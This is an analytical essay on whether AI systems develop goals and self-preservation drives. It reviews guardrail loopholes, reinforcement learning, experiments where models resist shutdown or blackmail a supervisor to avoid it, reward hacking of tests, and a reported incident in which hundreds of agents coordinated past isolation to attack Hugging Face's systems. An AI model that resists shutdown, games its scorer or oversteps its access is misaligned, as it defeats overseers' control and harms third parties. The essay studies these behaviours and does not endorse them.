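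The same thing can happen with a guardrail, where the consequences are worse. Suppose it wrongly passes one harmful plan in a thousand. Someone who considers ten harmful plans has about a 1% chance of getting one through. A program that considers 10,000 will get ten through on average, and it will carry out one of them if it looks more profitable than the safe plans. The theorem about dangerous predictors doesn't rule this out, because it concerns harm from the predictor's own answers, and Bengio and colleagues explicitly exclude agents built on top of the predictor.

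In the 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues recognise that a capable AI might look for loopholes in a safety rule. Their proposed guardrail would reject requests that rest on contradictory or very improbable assumptions, and they require it to be at least as capable as the AI it supervises. It would also consider every plausible reading of a safety rule and block an action if the risk of violating the rule under any of them is too high. These precautions should make the guardrail's mistakes rarer, but the program's search will still tend to find those that remain.

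A predictor used in scientific research could gradually become part of an agent. Bengio and colleagues want Scientist AI to suggest experiments as well as explain results. A separate generator, trained on simulated results, would be more likely to propose experiments that should reveal more about which theory is correct. A guardrail would screen its proposals, and people would perform or simulate the experiments. If laboratory robots replaced those people, the whole system would be a knowledge-seeking agent, even though the predictor and the generator hadn't changed.

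### Whether people will settle for answers

In a 2016 essay, the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen argued that agents will tend to replace tool AIs. One reason he gave is that a tool that recommends a trade has to wait for a person to approve it, while an agent can trade at once, so the owners of tools have a financial incentive to let them act. His other reason is that acting makes a system more intelligent, because a system that can choose its own data, experiments and computations should learn faster than one that takes whatever people give it. This second reason suggests that the most capable systems will probably include some way of deciding what to find out. It doesn't show that a predictor must have goals, because a fixed procedure can make some of these decisions, as it does in programs that select their own computations.

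Rohin Shah pointed out in 2019 that people's wish for help with their goals doesn't by itself give them a reason to build AI with goals. The person and the AI together only need to work towards what the person wants, just as a map can help a driver reach a destination without having a goal of its own. This is a good answer to the claim that useful AI must have goals, but it doesn't remove the pressure that Branwen described, because a person still has to be there to act on the AI's output.

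The pressure is likely to grow as AI gets cheaper and faster. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) conservatively estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload will fall at least fourfold each year. If it fell fourfold each year, work that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. They expect that any mental work that still required people would then become an economic bottleneck, increasing the pressure to automate it.

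When a person must approve each of an AI's suggestions, the person's speed limits how fast the work can go. Suppose a system needs a minute to propose a step and a person needs a minute to approve it. If the system becomes a hundred times faster, each step still takes 60.6 seconds, almost all of it waiting for the person. Making the system even faster would hardly help, but removing the person would make each step about a hundred times faster. Some users will accept the delay, as hospitals and courts often do, but a company may find that hard if its competitors have stopped waiting for approval.

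Wiblin says the biggest practical objection to Scientist AI, until recently, was the demand for agents. Bengio answers that newer research shows how to turn the honest predictor into a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees. If that works, customers could have the speed they want, and the goals would be in code that people can inspect instead of hidden in a network. But the guardrail would then replace the person who used to approve each step, and it would have to hold up against a search that can try thousands of plans in the time it takes someone to read one.

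## How training gives a system goals nobody wrote in

Scientist AI is still a proposal, and companies train today's models differently. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (September 2026), Bengio describes two stages. Developers first train a model to imitate an enormous amount of human writing. They then train it by trial and error, rewarding correct answers, completed tasks and replies that raters like. Developers don't have to specify a lasting goal at either stage, yet the finished models often behave as though they had one.

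### Imitating people who want things

Most writers have an aim, and a program that predicts their next words does better if it infers that aim. Suppose the residents of a town write to the council about a planned bypass. Half support it and half oppose it, and 90% of the supporters' sentences are in favour, compared with 10% of the opponents'. A predictor that ignores what each writer wants can do no better than give a favourable sentence a probability of one half each time, so its average logarithmic penalty is 0.69 per sentence. Once a predictor has inferred which side the writer is on, its average penalty falls to 0.33. Training therefore strengthens whatever parts of the network keep track of the writer's aim.

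A model can track a writer's aim without sharing it, just as a novelist can describe a murderer's aims without sharing them. But a prompt can make the model act on that aim. Given the opening of an angry letter about a bypass, it will go on arguing against the bypass, and if a harness lets it send email, the letter will reach real councillors. Bengio points out that human text carries its writers' goals, and that self-preservation and control over one's circumstances are pervasive themes in it.

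Drexler calls this route the mimicry channel in *The Resource Frame*, the January 2026 revision of his essay. He thinks a pattern a model learns this way depends on context and is easier to change than an animal's drives, because the model isn't organised around it.

Imitation can also train a tendency into a model's weights, so that it can appear without a special prompt. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers further trained a model on single-turn exchanges where an AI treats its own operation as worth preserving. In one, the AI is asked "Are you alive?" and answers that it isn't biologically alive, and that a shutdown would lose accumulated context and unfinished work.

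Another AI model then talked with the trained model for up to eight turns about shutdown, replacement or deactivation, and a judge scored each conversation for self-preservation from 1 to 10. In a conversation that scored 8, the model was staffing a university help desk during an account migration. It argued that it should be kept running but did not refuse or deceive anyone. Training on answers that gave practical reasons for continuing but left out the AI's personal stake had a weaker effect than training on answers that included it.

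The experiment shows that imitation can turn a line in a script into a tendency that appears in new situations. But the researchers wrote this script on purpose, and such material is much more diluted in ordinary training data.

### Strengthening whatever worked

Reinforcement learning makes behaviour that scores well more likely. In its simplest form, the change to the parameters is

Δθ = η(R − b)∇ log p(a)

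Here θ is the model's parameters, a is what the model did, and p(a) is the probability it gave to doing that. ∇ log p(a) is the direction in which to change the parameters to make the behaviour more probable. R is the reward, b is the average reward for similar attempts, and η is a small number that sets the step size. If a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0, and 60% of attempts succeed, each success moves the parameters toward the behaviour with a weight of 0.4, and each failure moves them away with a weight of 0.6.

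The reward affects only the size of each training update and whether it makes the behaviour more or less likely. The model doesn't receive the reward, and there is no reward in ordinary use. But as Bengio observes, a trained system keeps behaving as if rewards were still coming.

The formula also doesn't describe what the developers intended. If raters prefer replies that agree with them, training makes the system more agreeable, to the point of flattery, even though the developers never asked for that. Bengio regards pleasing the raters as a vague, informal goal of such a system.

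### Learning to search

Reinforcement could leave a model with only a large set of habits, or it could build a procedure inside the model that compares possible actions by their consequences and picks the best. In 2019, Evan Hubinger and colleagues named this second outcome *mesa-optimisation*, meaning that the training process, itself an optimiser, has produced another optimiser. The new optimiser's goal is whatever happened to work in training.

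Suppose a programmer trains robots on mazes in which the exit is always beside a green door. One robot learns to turn left at every pillar, and another learns to plan routes to green doors. Both may reach the exit every time. If someone then moves the pillars, the first robot gets lost, while the second still finds the shortest way to a green door. If someone also moves the exit away from the green door, the second robot will still navigate competently, but to the green door instead of the exit the programmer wanted it to reach.

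In 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to collect a coin in a video game where the coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When they put the coin elsewhere, the agent often ran past it to the end. Running right takes no planning, so this experiment doesn't show that training produces a system that searches through possible actions. Language models that reason at length are better evidence, because they compare options in writing before they act. Arghal and colleagues used probes to recover some of a model's upcoming moves in a maze, which suggests that some planning also happens inside the network.

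In *How could a machine end up with its own priorities?*, an online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that drives are so useful for hard tasks that training will produce them, even if they aren't the drives developers intended. They accept that a simple drug might cure Alzheimer's disease and that an AI with good intuitions about drugs might find it, but they think a cure for ageing would take an AI that decides what it needs to know, runs its own experiments and keeps going when they fail.

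They return to Soares's example of evolution, which gave people desires for things like hot meals instead of a desire for descendants. They add that people who pursued those things hard still left more descendants than people who didn't. In their AI example, OpenAI's o1 worked around a fault in a computer-security test, although OpenAI had trained it to solve puzzles in general rather than to hack.

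This is a good reason to expect training on long tasks to strengthen persistence, but it gives less support to the idea that all the persistence will be in the model. Yudkowsky and Soares credit humanity's achievements to tenacious individuals and institutions, and an institution can pursue a cure for decades with staff who work regular hours.

### Which motives survive training

Training could strengthen many motives besides persistence. In 2025, Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, proposed a way to work out which ones. In their behavioural selection model, a motive gains influence during training to the extent that the behaviour it causes leads training to reinforce it. Applying the model means tracing how the motive affects the system's actions, how those actions affect the score, and how the score changes the parameters. If a motive makes no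 difference to the score, training exerts no direct pressure to strengthen or remove it.

Suppose a company rewards a coding agent whenever its program passes a set of tests. On one task in ten, a fault in the tests lets a program pass without doing its job. An agent that aims to do what the user asked leaves the fault alone and passes 60% of the time, while one that aims to pass the tests uses the fault and passes 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 1 = 64% of the time.

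Suppose one network contains both motives, and the motive to do what the user asked starts with ten times the influence of the motive to pass the tests. If each round of training multiplies a motive's influence in proportion to its pass rate, the ratio shifts toward the motive to pass the tests by a factor of 0.64/0.60, or about 1.067, per round. The two motives have equal influence after about 36 rounds, and after 100 rounds the motive to pass the tests has more than 60 times the influence of the other.

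The network might also contain a motive to carry out some private project after training ends. An agent with this motive would also try to pass the tests, faults included, because training would otherwise change it. Its pass rate is again 64%, so training doesn't change the ratio between this motive and the motive to pass tests for their own sake. If planning for the project lowered the pass rate to 63.5%, the project motive would lose a little over half its relative influence in 100 rounds.

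Mallen and Shlegeris likewise find that the same training is compatible with very different motives, including a collection of habits with no single aim. Which motive the system ends up with therefore depends partly on what the network contained when that training began, much of which came from imitation.

The same reasoning applies to a drive to stay switched on. If nothing ever interrupts the agent during training, the drive makes no difference to the score. But suppose a stop notice appears in 5% of tasks, and an unfinished task counts as a failure. An agent that ignores the notices passes 60% of its tasks, while one that stops when told to passes 57%. Training then favours ignoring stop notices, even though nobody has rewarded survival and the agent may have no interest in it. The developers could reverse this by scoring a prompt stop as a success and a refusal as a failure. The agent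 that stops would then score 62%, and the agent that refuses would score 57%.

The figures are only illustrative, because real training adjusts billions of numbers at once rather than choosing among a few distinct motives. But the stop-notice example shows how a system could learn to resist shutdown without any drive to survive.

### Whether selection favours survival

Natural selection gave animals their survival drives, but Drexler thinks this is no reason to expect the same from AI training, which selects for something else. An organism has to stay alive, repair itself, act on its surroundings and reproduce, or its line ends. An AI system doesn't have to do any of these, because engineers can copy it, update it from outside, and pause it until they have a task for it. Training selects parameters for how well they perform a task, and the objective doesn't include the system's own persistence.

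Drexler adds that a failed organism contributes nothing to the next generation, whereas a half-trained network that performs badly still holds information that later training builds on. Copies of a system can also pool what they learn, so knowledge can last even if no individual copy does.

He compares AI to domestic animals, which people bred to be useful and pleasing, so he worries less about systems that fight for survival than about systems that please people in harmful ways, as social media feeds do. He also argues that a few safe designs would be enough to refute his opponents. This is a fair reply to the standing-drive view, but many people who worry about AI claim only that the designs companies are likely to choose will produce dangerous agency, and the existence of safer designs doesn't refute that claim.

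Boudry similarly distinguishes two things that people call goals: an evolved creature's drives, which it brings to every situation and which are tied to a sense of self, and a program's narrow targets, which depend on context. His example is deception. A moth with deceptive wing markings doesn't know it is deceiving anyone, but its genes become more common if the trick works. In his view, a deployed language model has no such stake, because its future doesn't depend on whether anyone believes it.

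During training, though, there is a feedback loop much like the moth's. If a misleading answer earns a higher score, reinforcement makes misleading answers more common. The loop spreads a behavior rather than the network itself, but the comparison still holds because individual moths don't survive either.

Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety expects selection to act on whole AI systems as well. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), he explains that natural selection needs only variation, some retention of traits from one generation to the next, and differences in how well the variants spread. AI development has all three, since companies build many systems, copy the successful ones and drop the rest.

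Hendrycks imagines one company that tells its agent never to break the law, and a less responsible one that tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent has more options, so it will tend to do better, and competition will push other companies toward agents like it. Agents that keep themselves running will also spread, for example by persuading their owners that an off switch makes them unreliable, or by becoming part of a power grid. Nobody has to intend this outcome, and careful developers can't prevent it if careless ones outcompete them. He also expects it to happen quickly, because a generation of AI systems could last only minutes.

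Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, accept that AI development could meet these conditions but deny that the conditions alone lead to selfishness. Dog breeding meets them too. When dogs attacked people, breeders often killed them or kept them from reproducing, and many breeds are meek and obedient as a result. For Boudry and Friederich, the crucial question is who controls reproduction. People decided what to build and release, so GPT-5 did not come about through GPT-4 competing with other models in the wild. Developers also borrow ideas freely from other lineages and make large leaps in design, which makes AI development less like the gradual evolution of a species.

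They don't assume a domesticated AI is safe, since people have bred vicious dogs and an army might want lethal AI. They also consider whether a clever system could hide its selfishness from the people selecting it, but reply that this assumes the selfishness Hendrycks's argument was supposed to explain. They agree with him, however, that AI systems would be very dangerous if they "go feral", meaning that they copy themselves without human supervision and compete for resources.

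Boudry and Friederich have the stronger argument as long as people decide which models to copy. Shkolnikov's controllers fit Hendrycks's picture more closely, but only because the simulation copied the ones that survived. Yet breeders also get whatever comes with the traits they select, and AI companies are selecting agents that finish long tasks despite obstacles. If these agents treat a stop notice as another obstacle, they could resist shutdown without having any interest in survival.

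### Experiments with a shutdown script

A model that resists shutdown may have a lasting drive to keep running. It may also be pursuing a task that the shutdown would interrupt, or playing a role, such as a science fiction computer threatened with shutdown. If the resistance comes from a lasting drive, it should continue after the task is finished. If it serves the task, it should stop when the task ends, and if it is part of a role, it should depend on the story in the prompt.

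In the best-known experiments, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research asked 13 models to solve a list of maths problems, using a command to fetch each one. Partway through, they told the model that fetching the next problem would run a script to shut it down. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) reports that the three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, avoided the shutdown and kept answering problems in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to allow the shutdown reduced the rate to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% when the instruction put shutdown above "literally any other instruction".

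Thorstad doesn't find the original result very surprising, because the models had a task and nothing indicated that the shutdown would do more than interrupt it. He also points out that most of the resistance to shutdown came from one model, and that nothing harmful depended on whether the models shut down.

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind ran a similar experiment and concluded that ambiguous instructions explain the resistance. They counted a model as complying only if its very next step was to run the shutdown command. Gemini 2.5 Pro complied in 7% of runs under the original instructions, and in 84% when they warned it that a shutdown might come and told it to comply. When they made clear that shutting down took priority over the maths, and explained how to do it, Gemini complied in all 1,000 runs. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time. Telling the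 models that they would be wiped and replaced by a newer model made no difference.

In another version, the shutdown order came only after the model had submitted its answers, and all three models always complied. This result is the most informative, because a model with a drive to keep running would still have had a reason to resist. In its written reasoning, Gemini also often treated the shutdown notice as part of a puzzle it was supposed to solve.

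Despite these results, a model may still have worked out that staying on would help with the maths, then obeyed because it gave clear instructions more weight. If so, a longer task or a vaguer instruction could bring the resistance back. But the model would still be resisting for the sake of a task, and one of Palisade's researchers has attributed much of the behaviour to something like a drive to complete tasks.

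This explanation fits less well with Palisade's finding, reported in *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026), that models resisted more when told they would never run again. That information should make no difference to a system whose only goal is to do the maths, but it might affect one that imitates human writing about death.

Aengus Lynch and colleagues, working with the AI company Anthropic, observed the behaviour that looks most like a drive to survive. They gave Claude 4 access to invented emails, from which it could infer that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. Claude threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. They tested 16 models in similar scenarios. In one variation, they assigned no goal and described the model's replacement as sharing its aims, and most models still resorted to blackmail.

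*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review of such studies, notes that the model could preserve its goal only by causing harm, so these scenarios may have tested problem-solving. Some models also appealed to their value to the company rather than to any interest of their own. The review concludes that the evidence can't yet distinguish self-preservation as a means to a goal from simpler patterns that a scenario's design triggers.

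The blackmail in the variation without an assigned goal is hard to explain as the pursuit of a task. It is easier to explain as the imitation of a role, since the secret affair and the five o'clock deadline are typical of a thriller. A lasting drive would also explain it, but then the models' compliance in the DeepMind experiment would need a further explanation.

### Stop orders for current models

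In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) tested seven current models with more ordinary interruptions. They took records of AI agents working on 150 software tasks, cut each record off at ten points, and inserted a message telling the agent to stop to see what the model did next. Each model received six versions of the message at each point, which makes 63,000 tests in all. The model could check a digital signature to confirm that the message came from its authorised operator.

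The models nearly always stopped. They failed to comply in 0.8% of tests based on SWE-bench, a collection of programming problems, and in 3.6% of those based on Terminal-Bench, a collection of command-line tasks. On SWE-chat, which contains real developers' conversations with coding agents, they failed in 1.4%. The highest rate for a single model was 11.7%, for Qwen 3.8 27B on Terminal-Bench, while GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 never exceeded 0.3% on any of the three.

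The models ignored or refused the order much more often when they couldn't check who had sent it. On Terminal-Bench, Qwen did so in 47.5% of these tests and Fable 5 in 23.0%, though Fable 5 always complied when it could check a signature. Part of the apparent resistance is therefore probably doubt about the sender, and some caution is sensible. When Biyani and colleagues planted a stop order in a file or database that the agent was reading, Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed it in 26 of 32 cases and Qwen in none.

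The remaining failures seem to have more to do with the task than with survival. Telling the agent that its task had been cancelled produced the least resistance in all three collections, though that message did not say that anyone would terminate the agent. The message announcing the end of "this instance" produced the most resistance in only one collection. On SWE-bench, resistance rose from 0.3% near the start of a record to 1.2% near the end, and claims to have nearly finished became more frequent. When one order to stop cited a nearly exhausted budget, Kimi K3 took it as a reason to hurry and apply its fix.

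The models' explanations have limited value because more than half of the failures on SWE-bench came with none. Some models also refused to stop after they had confirmed the signature, so doubt about the sender can't explain every failure. The models may also have recognised that they were being tested. Two other AI models read the transcripts and, on average, put the probability that those from SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench were evaluations at about 0.95 or higher.

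Biyani and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only goals the model found in its text, and that an agent with a goal from training might more strongly resist an order to stop. Their method would also miss an agent that kept its operator from ever sending the order. Their results are therefore good evidence that models sometimes put a task ahead of an order to stop, but weak evidence for or against lasting drives.

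### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on computer-security exercises broke into Hugging Face's systems. Two investigators from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research studied the agents' records at OpenAI. According to their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), about 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

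OpenAI had unintentionally made many of the agents' tasks impossible. The agents looked for a general way to get the automatic scorer to pass them anyway, which led to the attack. Wijk and colleagues found that the attack seemed "primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer" and less by stealing answer keys. This resembles the motive to pass the tests in the coding example, but the agents pursued it much further than anyone had planned for.

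A drive to survive is a poor explanation of what the agents did. Some ran experiments that could wreck their own runs so that the others could learn from the result. These volunteers often gave up little, because the agents recruiting them looked for ones with little budget left, and told at least one that it had no score left to lose. Even so, an agent with a strong drive to keep running would probably not have volunteered.

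It is harder to explain why the agents helped one another. At the height of the attack, more than 90% of the agents active on the shared message board quickly joined in. Wijk and colleagues report that the agents recognised the attack as out of scope and unethical, but expected it to be broadly useful and were generally inclined to help their peers. Bengio argues that agents seeking reward will collaborate whenever their goals overlap. That would explain why agents traded information, but not why an agent that could no longer pass its own task would help others pass theirs.

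Imitation may better explain why models acted to preserve other models in a University of California study reported by Fortune (2026). The researchers suggest that the models may be copying people's instinct to protect loved ones and even strangers, though they also mention a general aversion to harming other agents.

The inclination to help peers is perhaps the strongest candidate so far for a lasting goal that nobody wrote in. It appeared in hundreds of agents with many different tasks, which suggests that it comes from the weights. But the agents were reading the same messages, many of which appealed to the good of the collective, and they could have helped each other because they picked up a role from those messages.

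Bengio hypothesises that incidents like this one result from the combination of imitation and reinforcement. In his view, a trained system searches, roughly, for the actions most likely to achieve its goals, and larger models trained for longer search better. He therefore expects such behaviour to become more serious unless developers change how they train their most advanced models.

The evidence about the agents' motives comes largely from other AI systems' summaries of the agents' reasoning. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) notes that the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that took part in the attack. The investigators noticed no lies in its analysis but weren't confident they would have caught any. The records don't show how the motives arose. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent researchers to find out whether particular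 runs of reinforcement learning strengthened the behaviour, which could take weeks or months.

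## What a driveless system would mean for instrumental convergence

The best-known argument that advanced AI would resist shutdown applies to any system that has motives, however it acquired them. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), Steve Omohundro imagined a robot whose only purpose is to play chess. Unless its designers took special precautions, he wrote, it would resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself, and take resources regardless of the danger to people. The robot can't win games while it is off, and more computers would help it win more. In a passage that Clark (2026) quotes in *The Veto Variable*, Omohundro attributed this behavior to "the intrinsic nature of goal driven systems".

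Omohundro called these tendencies drives, but nobody builds them in. The robot works them out from its goal of winning, or acts as if it had. Bostrom thinks the word is misleading because it suggests an inner tug that willpower might resist. He points out that most people have good reason to file a tax return, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it. Omohundro's argument assumes that the AI already has a goal, so it can't be used to show that every AI must want something.

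Bostrom's 2012 version, the instrumental convergence thesis, also starts explicitly from agents that have goals. Some means, such as staying in existence and gathering resources, would help an agent achieve a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. His case for self-preservation begins with a goal that extends some way into the future. An agent that still exists later can often do something to further that goal, so it has a reason to survive even if it places no value on its own survival.

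Bostrom thinks that for software, keeping the same goal may matter more than keeping the same body. A program that can copy itself loses little when one copy ends, whereas a change of goal might leave nothing working towards the old one. He allows exceptions. For example, an agent might adopt the goal of keeping its promises, and let others inspect that goal, because nobody would trade with it otherwise.

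### Four outcomes and a switch

Alex Turner and colleagues turned part of this argument into a theorem in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). In a simple example, a system can either accept shutdown, which leads to a single outcome D, or stay on and choose among three outcomes, A, B and C. It assigns a value to each outcome and pursues the highest-valued one.

An observer who knows nothing about those values might treat them as four independent draws from the same continuous distribution. Ties then have probability zero, and each outcome is equally likely to have the highest value. Staying on is best if that outcome is A, B or C, which has probability 3/4.

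The argument also works without random draws. There are 24 ways to assign the values 1, 2, 3 and 4 to the four outcomes. The 4 goes to A, B or C in 18 of them and to D in the other six. Swapping D's value with that of A, B or C turns any system that prefers shutdown into one that prefers to stay on. Turner and colleagues' theorem relies on symmetries of this kind, and "most" in the theorem refers to a count of possible goals.

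They use *power* to mean, roughly, how well an agent could do from a given position, averaged over the goals it might have. If each outcome's value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, a system that accepts shutdown gets 0.5 on average, and one that can pick the best of three outcomes gets 0.75.

If the system values all four outcomes equally, every choice is optimal and the tendency disappears. The calculation above excludes this case because exact ties have zero probability under a continuous distribution. A system without preferences therefore falls outside the calculation, rather than being a rare exception to the 3/4 result.

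Such a system wouldn't necessarily allow a shutdown. When every choice is equally good, something other than a goal has to decide what the system does. If it picks at random between the two buttons, it stays on half the time. If it picks at random among the four outcomes, it stays on three quarters of the time, even though it has no preference. If its default is to do as people tell it, it shuts down when they say so. Having no goal removes a reason to resist, but developers would still have to check the defaults.

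The 3/4 also assumes that staying on costs nothing. Let c be the cost of avoiding shutdown, on the same scale from 0 to 1. The chance that staying on is worth it becomes

3/4 − c + c⁴/4

At c = 0.25 this is almost exactly 50%, and at c = 0.5 it is about 27%. A system's likelihood of resisting therefore depends on how strongly it prefers one outcome to another, which counting its goals does not measure.

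### From possible goals to trained systems

Turner and colleagues' theorem applies to an agent that acts optimally on a fixed reward function in a simplified environment with a finite number of states. A neural network may not have a fixed reward function or act optimally, and training doesn't pick a goal at random from all possible goals. For instance, if developers count stopping promptly as a success, they make goals that favour shutdown more likely. In the small problem, this might mean drawing D's value from between 0 and 4 while the other three stay between 0 and 1. Staying on is then best with probability 3/16, or about 19%, although it still leads to three times as many outcomes. Training that penalises unfinished work could instead raise that probability.

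Later theorems relax some of these assumptions. Clark reports that Turner and Prasad Tadepalli extended the result in 2022 to many decision rules that aren't optimal, provided someone could redirect the rule from one goal to another. In 2023, Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar considered only goals compatible with a system's training, and argued that an agent with one of those goals would probably avoid shutdown in a new situation. But they too assume that the trained agent has picked up some goal. In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad groups these results with Turner's and asks how much they reveal about the risk of an existential catastrophe. They reveal very little about a system that may have no goal, because none of them includes an estimate of how often training produces a goal.

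### Goals that end and goals that don't

Most systems people use fall somewhere between having no goal and having a goal like that of Omohundro's chess player. A system's incentive to preserve itself depends on how much of its goal a shutdown would prevent it from achieving, and that depends largely on when the goal ends.

The goal with the shortest time horizon is to answer the present question well. Once the system has answered, all later outcomes have equal value under this goal, including being switched off. A shutdown partway through would spoil the answer, so the system has a reason to keep running until it finishes, which may take a few seconds or, for some models, several hours. The goal of giving good answers in general also covers questions nobody has asked yet. A system with that goal would have a reason to still be running when people ask them, just as an oracle scored on its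 accuracy over many years might have a reason to make the world more predictable.

A goal can also end when a task is done. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia who wants only to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible. Inventing new technology or hoarding resources would be irrational for her, since it would delay the milk. A shutdown on the way to the shop would frustrate her goal, though perhaps not by much. If the milk has a 95% chance of arriving when Sia carries it and a 90% chance when a person takes over, avoiding shutdown raises the chance of delivery by five percentage points. Once she has delivered the milk, avoiding shutdown does nothing for her goal. This fits the Google DeepMind experiment in which models always complied with a shutdown order given after they had submitted their answers.

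A task ends cleanly only if the system can regard it as finished. If Sia instead wanted to make the probability of delivery as high as possible, she could go back and check. A check might raise her confidence from 99% to 99.9%, and another from 99.9% to 99.99%. Each gain is ten times smaller than the last but never zero, so if nothing penalized the time she spent, she would never stop checking. A small penalty for each minute of running would make her stop, as would a goal that counts 99% as good enough.

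When a user supplies the goal, the system's response to being stopped depends on what it has taken from the request. Suppose a user types "book me a flight to Lisbon", then changes her mind and types "stop". If the system's goal is a booked flight, her second message is an obstacle, as it would be for any unfinished task. If its goal is to do whatever she currently wants, the second message means the booking no longer matters, and the system has no reason to go on. Both versions would behave identically until she changed her mind, so a developer who tested only successful bookings couldn't tell them apart.

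The second version has its own weakness, because a system that wants to satisfy its user's current wishes might do so more easily by changing those wishes. For example, it could persuade her that she would like to go somewhere with cheaper flights. This would be an attempt to influence the person who controls the switch, although it wouldn't be self-preservation.

A standing drive with no end point gives the strongest reason to avoid shutdown. Consider a system that wants a warehouse to be fully stocked every day and counts each day as worth γ times the day before, where γ is a number below 1. If the shelves would stand empty without it, a shutdown today costs it

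1 + γ + γ² + ... = 1/(1 − γ)

days of full shelves. With γ at 0.5, that is two days, and it would hardly be worth a struggle. With γ at 0.99 it is 100 days, and with γ at 0.999 it is 1,000. The reason to resist never expires, because the goal can never be complete. It does shrink if somebody else would keep the shelves stocked.

A permanent drive does not necessarily produce instrumental goals such as self-preservation. Walter's tortoise roamed for as long as its battery lasted, but it did nothing to protect its switch because it could not foresee what flipping the switch would do. So even if the standing-drive view is right that every activated intelligence has a lasting drive, Omohundro's conclusion does not follow. The drive would also have to be directed at future outcomes, and the system would have to recognise that a shutdown affects them.

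### How strong the convergence is

Critics dispute both which systems the thesis covers and how strongly it applies to systems that clearly have goals.

Gallow first asks why an intelligent agent couldn't play chess, manage people's finances and direct air traffic without wanting to do any of it, or wanting anything else. He calls this a fair concern but sets it aside, granting that Sia has desires and that these could be desires for anything.

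Gallow then separates two claims that people often confuse: that power or money *would be useful* to Sia if she had it, and that it would be rational for her to *pursue* it. Only the second claim predicts behaviour. A billion dollars would help Gallow achieve his own ends, but he isn't likely to try to become a billionaire, because it would take time and he might fail. One might reply that a superintelligence could get rich at almost no cost. Gallow answers that a cost is something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who assumes that Sia's costs are low is assuming something about her desires, which the argument was supposed to leave open.

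To test the second claim, he assigns a random number to every way the world might turn out, representing how strongly Sia desires it, and asks which options in a given decision have a better than equal chance of being the rational one. He shows that for any two options with different expected consequences, infinitely many possible desires favour each one, so any convergence must depend on the proportion of possible desires that favours each option.

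He finds three biases, the first of which is towards options that leave less to chance. To see roughly why, suppose Sia chooses among outcome X, outcome Y, and a coin flip between two other outcomes, with all four values drawn uniformly from between 0 and 1. The flip is worth the average of its two outcomes, and averages are seldom extreme, so it is the best option only 29% of the time instead of a third. The second bias is towards preserving her desires, as Bostrom expected, and the third is towards options that leave her more choices later.

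Gallow finds no such bias towards survival, self-improvement, new technology or resources. This is consistent with the 3/4 in the small decision problem, because staying on in that problem also leaves the system more choices. In other problems, surviving can leave a system fewer choices. A space probe, for example, might have to choose between waiting safely in storage, with nothing to decide, and flying a mission that would give it many decisions to make and then destroy it. A bias towards having more choices favours the mission.

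*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) reaches a much less reassuring conclusion. It models the universe as a set of regions and gives the agent a value for the final state of each one. The agent can use resources to act in any region, and some actions produce more resources than they consume. A plan is a "cheap lunch" if it returns all the resources it borrows and yields extra. For example, building solar panels uses energy, but the panels eventually produce more than that.

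An agent might care only about what happens in its own region, while people live in the one next door. Covering the neighbours' land with solar panels takes 10 units of energy and returns 30. The agent doesn't care what happens to the land, so it will build if it has any use for the 20 extra units. Benson-Tilsen and Soares think it would trade with the neighbours only as long as trade brought in more than force. They add that the people might not be safe even if the agent placed some value on their region. It would still build if it valued the 20 units more than the neighbours' homes.

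The two papers differ partly because they treat time differently. The agent in Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model values only the final state of the universe, so a plan that takes longer is no worse. Sia's milk has to arrive quickly, and a cheap lunch returns the resources it uses but not the time. Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model is therefore a better guide to an agent with a distant or unlimited aim than to one with a short, urgent task.

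Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model also shows what happens without a goal. Its basic result is that an agent can add a cheap lunch in a region it doesn't care about and do just as well as before. To do better, the agent needs a use for the extra resources in some other region. An agent indifferent to every region has no such use, so halting at once is as good as taking over the universe. The model doesn't specify how an agent chooses between equally good plans, so it doesn't predict that this agent would halt.

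Some critics reject a bias that even Gallow accepts. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* argues that rational agents have no general tendency to preserve their goals. Once an agent gives up a goal, it no longer has that goal, so it isn't failing to take the means to a goal it has. The paper argues that since the convergence thesis concerns only the choice of means, it gives the agent no reason to keep the goal.

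Suppose someone training for a marathon is offered a pill that would remove all his interest in running. After taking it, he would stop training, and he wouldn't be neglecting any aim of his own by doing so. But he has to decide while he still wants to run, and he can foresee that the pill would keep him from the race. That forecast seems relevant to his decision. Even if rationality doesn't strictly require him to refuse the pill, a system that chooses actions by their expected effect on its present goal will tend to refuse such a change, and that tendency is enough for predicting its behaviour.

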